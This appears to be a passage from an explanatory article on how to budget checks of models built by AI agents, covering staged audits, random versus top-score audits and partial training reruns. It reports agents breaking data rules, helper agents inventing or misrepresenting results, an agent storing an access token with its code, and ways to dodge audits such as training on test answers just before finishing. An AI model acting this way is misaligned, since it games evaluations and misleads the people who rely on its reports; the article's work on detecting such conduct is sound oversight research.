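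A private test set also loses some of its value whenever someone uses its scores to choose a model. If the utility retires the $1,200 set of messages after 20 final tests, each test uses up $60 of the set's value. The utility can reduce that cost by using other data to choose between models. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated picking the best of several compliant flight models, choosing by the evaluation file gave the same median quality as choosing by the hidden test. But the evaluation file had 100,000 flights, and choosing by a small file would be less reliable.

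### The price of reading a long run

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. In each of the two main runs, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a $3,000 budget for language-model use. The graders rejected both resulting papers.

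The two agents used $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, according to R&D World. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that analysing the agents' logs took the team "over a hundred hours". If those hours went mostly to the two main runs, the analysis cost more than the language-model use at any wage above about $24 an hour. The study also included two pilot runs and a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the analysis may have taken less time per run.

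The team found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. It did find five cases in which helper agents had invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught all of them before the final draft. In one run, the agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, with its code. Kirgis and colleagues spent the hundred hours mainly trying to understand why the agents' research was poor, so that figure doesn't show how long a simple search for rule violations would take.

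Grading the papers took experts days, so the study covered only two. Language models can grade much more cheaply, although the savings depend on the model. The Decoder reported that human grading for PaperBench in 2025 took dozens of hours and cost thousands of dollars per paper. A judge based on o3-mini cost $66 and matched human judgement with 83% accuracy, while one based on o1 cost $830 and reached 84%. Both models are long out of date, but paying more than twelve times as much for one extra percentage point is a poor use of a checking budget.

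In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts, but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it could recognise a good one. A checker could use automated reviewers to collect possible problems, then pay an expert to decide which ones matter.

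### A cheap order and a thorough one

Suppose agents have built 100 message-sorting models for the utility, which needs only one. It could put every model through every check, or work in stages:

1. Rescore all 100 on private messages.
2. Audit the code of the highest-scoring models, working down the list until three pass.
3. Retrain those three with five new seeds each.
4. Label fresh messages and test the model it intends to use.

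The table is based on the assumptions that rescoring costs $0.50 per model, an audit takes one hour at $80, each retraining costs $30, and the utility has to audit ten models to find three that pass.

| Check | Every model | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore on private messages | $50 | $50 |
| Audit the code | $8,000 | $800 |
| Retrain with five seeds | $15,000 | $450 |
| Label 2,400 fresh messages | $1,200 | $1,200 |
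| **Total** | **$24,250** | **$2,500** |

The staged order costs about a tenth as much. Its main disadvantage is that a good method with an unlucky score may never reach the later stages. The utility would also learn little about how often its agents break the rules, which would matter if it planned to keep using them.

The order of the stages affects the cost because a model that fails one check doesn't need the next. If the checks fail models independently, the cheapest order starts with the one that has the lowest ratio

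$$\frac{c}{q}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check and $q$ is the chance that it rejects a model. Suppose an audit rejects 70% of the leaders and retraining rejects 10%. The ratio is about $114 for the audit and $1,500 for retraining. Auditing first costs an average of $80 + 0.3 × $150 = $125 per model, while retraining first costs $150 + 0.9 × $80 = $222.

The time a check takes can change the order in which to run the checks. If a check takes months but costs little, such as waiting for bursts, the utility should save the predictions immediately and run the other checks while it waits.

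Rejecting rule-breaking models before ranking the rest would be a lot of work if someone had to read every program, but automatic traces leave far fewer to read. Agents delivered 581 programs across all three parts of the flight-delay study, and after the traces, people had to read at most 27. The utility can run similar traces before it ranks its models. It should still read the code of the top-ranked models, because a trace finds only the kinds of violation it was designed to find.

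It should also limit how many models it orders. In the flight-delay study, going from three attempts to ten raised the median AUC of the best compliant model by another 0.0055 and cost about $6 more in language-model use, but fully auditing the seven extra models would cost $560. The benefit may also shrink on later data, since the gain from making three attempts instead of one fell from 0.0081 on 2006 flights to 0.0022 on 2007 flights.

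Whether even $2,500 is worth spending depends on the decision. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka give an illustration in which a team sees a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive. A false alarm costs $10 and a missed case costs $100. They compare two of their models, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471:

| Cases the team can review each month | Positive cases the 0.7695 model catches, compared with the other | Monthly benefit of the 0.7695 model (rounded) |
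|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 41 fewer | −$4,500 |
| 20,000 | 64 more | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | 252 more | $27,700 |

If the team can review 100,000 cases, choosing the wrong model costs almost $28,000 a month. A $2,500 check would pay for itself within a month if it had at least a 9% chance of preventing that mistake. But a team that can review only 5,000 cases would do better with the model that has the lower AUC. That team would waste money measuring AUC precisely when it could instead count the positive cases among the 5,000 that each model ranks highest.

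### Random audits and audits of the leaders

In the main part of the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs, or 3.2%, broke the data rules. If a checker had audited 20 runs at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would have been about

$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{20} \approx 0.48$$

The checker would need about 92 random audits for a 95% chance. Auditing the ten runs with the highest scores would have found seven of the ten violations. In the part of the study with a larger language model, eight of 156 runs broke the rules, and the same approach would have found six of them.

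Auditing the highest-scoring runs first works well when breaking the rules raises the score and the checker wants only one good model. But the checker has to continue until a run passes. In the main group, the top seven runs had all broken the rules, so auditing only the top three would have left no model to use.

Auditing the highest-scoring runs first fails when a violation doesn't raise the score. One of the ten rule-breaking runs scored below the program that the agents started with, so it would have been among the last checked. Missing such a violation does little harm if the utility uses only the top-scoring model, but it matters if the utility uses many of the models or if the rule protects customers. An agent that copies complaint records into its folder violates the customers' privacy even if its model is useless.

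Auditing the top ten runs also gives a badly distorted estimate of how common violations are, because extrapolating from them would suggest that 70% of all runs broke the rules. Random audits avoid this bias, but 20 are too few for a precise estimate. If all 20 are clean, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Developers could also exploit a fixed cut-off. If a contest gives prizes to the top 50 entries but audits only the top ten, a cheater has a reason to aim for 11th place. This is plausible because the BestPetting team in the PetFinder.my contest used its stolen answers sparingly to keep its score believable. The host can audit every prize-winning entry, or audit the top ten and a few lower-ranked entries chosen at random after the deadline.

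If the utility can afford 20 audits, it could audit the top ten models and ten chosen at random from the rest. In the flight-delay study, the ten random audits would have had only about a 10% chance of finding one of the three remaining violations. Random audits are a poor way to catch individual violations that rare, but they could reveal that violations are common outside the top ten.

### Models that are too expensive to retrain

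Rank and colleagues note that official post-training of a language model takes thousands of GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, retraining a model that took 5,000 hours would cost $15,000, and retraining it with five seeds would cost $75,000, which few checkers could pay for every model.

The checker can still re-evaluate the weights and review the code, as PostTrainBench's organisers do. A checker in this position should spend more on fresh test questions and on comparing the training data with the test set, because a model that memorised the answers can also score well when its weights are re-evaluated.

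Skipping execution saves even more. PaperBench's code-only variant costs 85% less to evaluate than the full benchmark, according to The Decoder. Checking only the code may be enough to sort a large number of submissions, but it leaves the reported results untested.

Rerunning part of the training is a possible compromise. Suppose the training system saved the complete state of the 5,000-hour run at 100 evenly spaced points. The checker can start from one saved state, run the recorded code on the recorded data for 50 hours, and check whether the result is close to the next saved state. Each segment costs $150 to rerun, so ten cost $1,500. If 20 of the 100 segments don't match the record, a checker who reruns ten at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one segment doesn't match, the chance is 10%.

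The checker should choose the segments after the run, so that the agent can't prepare for the check. The checker should always include the last segment, because training on a few hundred test answers takes very little time and an agent could easily do it just before finishing. The training system should also keep the saved states where the agent can't access them. For a model with four billion parameters, 100 copies of the weights alone take 800 gigabytes, and an exact restart requires saving more than the weights.

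Rerunning segments of training can confirm that the recorded code and data produced the delivered weights, but it doesn't reveal leakage in the data or what the method would score with another seed. To see the effect of the seed, the checker could retrain a much smaller model with several seeds, although the result might not hold for the large one.

### Who should pay for the checks and run them

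The utility has the strongest reason to pay for the checks because it loses money if a bad model passes. It should also control them, because an agent's developer benefits from a good result. The developer can still do part of the work by supplying a complete log and a script that runs without help, which take much less effort to produce during the work than to reconstruct afterwards.

In Parameter Golf, the cloud company Runpod sponsored $1,000,000 of computing, which helped more people take part. OpenAI reran the record entries and handled the reviews. Community members took on some of the work by building tools that helped newcomers check whether their entries followed the rules before submitting them. A sponsor that pays for more entries should also set aside money for checking them.

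A host could charge each entrant for a rerun and refund the fee if the result holds up. A fee of $4 would cover one retraining in a contest like Parameter Golf without keeping out many people. Charging for an hour of expert reading would keep out more, so it makes more sense for the host to pay for audits and limit the number of entries.

Outside checkers can have their own interests. Kirgis and colleagues received funding from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its own model. The graders had spent months answering the same research questions and knew that agents had written the papers. Some of the core team were also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs.

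The team disclosed these possible biases, recorded the predictions of twelve collaborators before the experiments, and published the experts' reviews. It also released logs so that others could check its interpretation, but held back the detailed logs for one of the two papers because the original research wasn't public yet. The utility can't publish its customers' messages either, but it could let a second reviewer, chosen by someone other than the first reviewer, read a sample of the same records under a confidentiality agreement.
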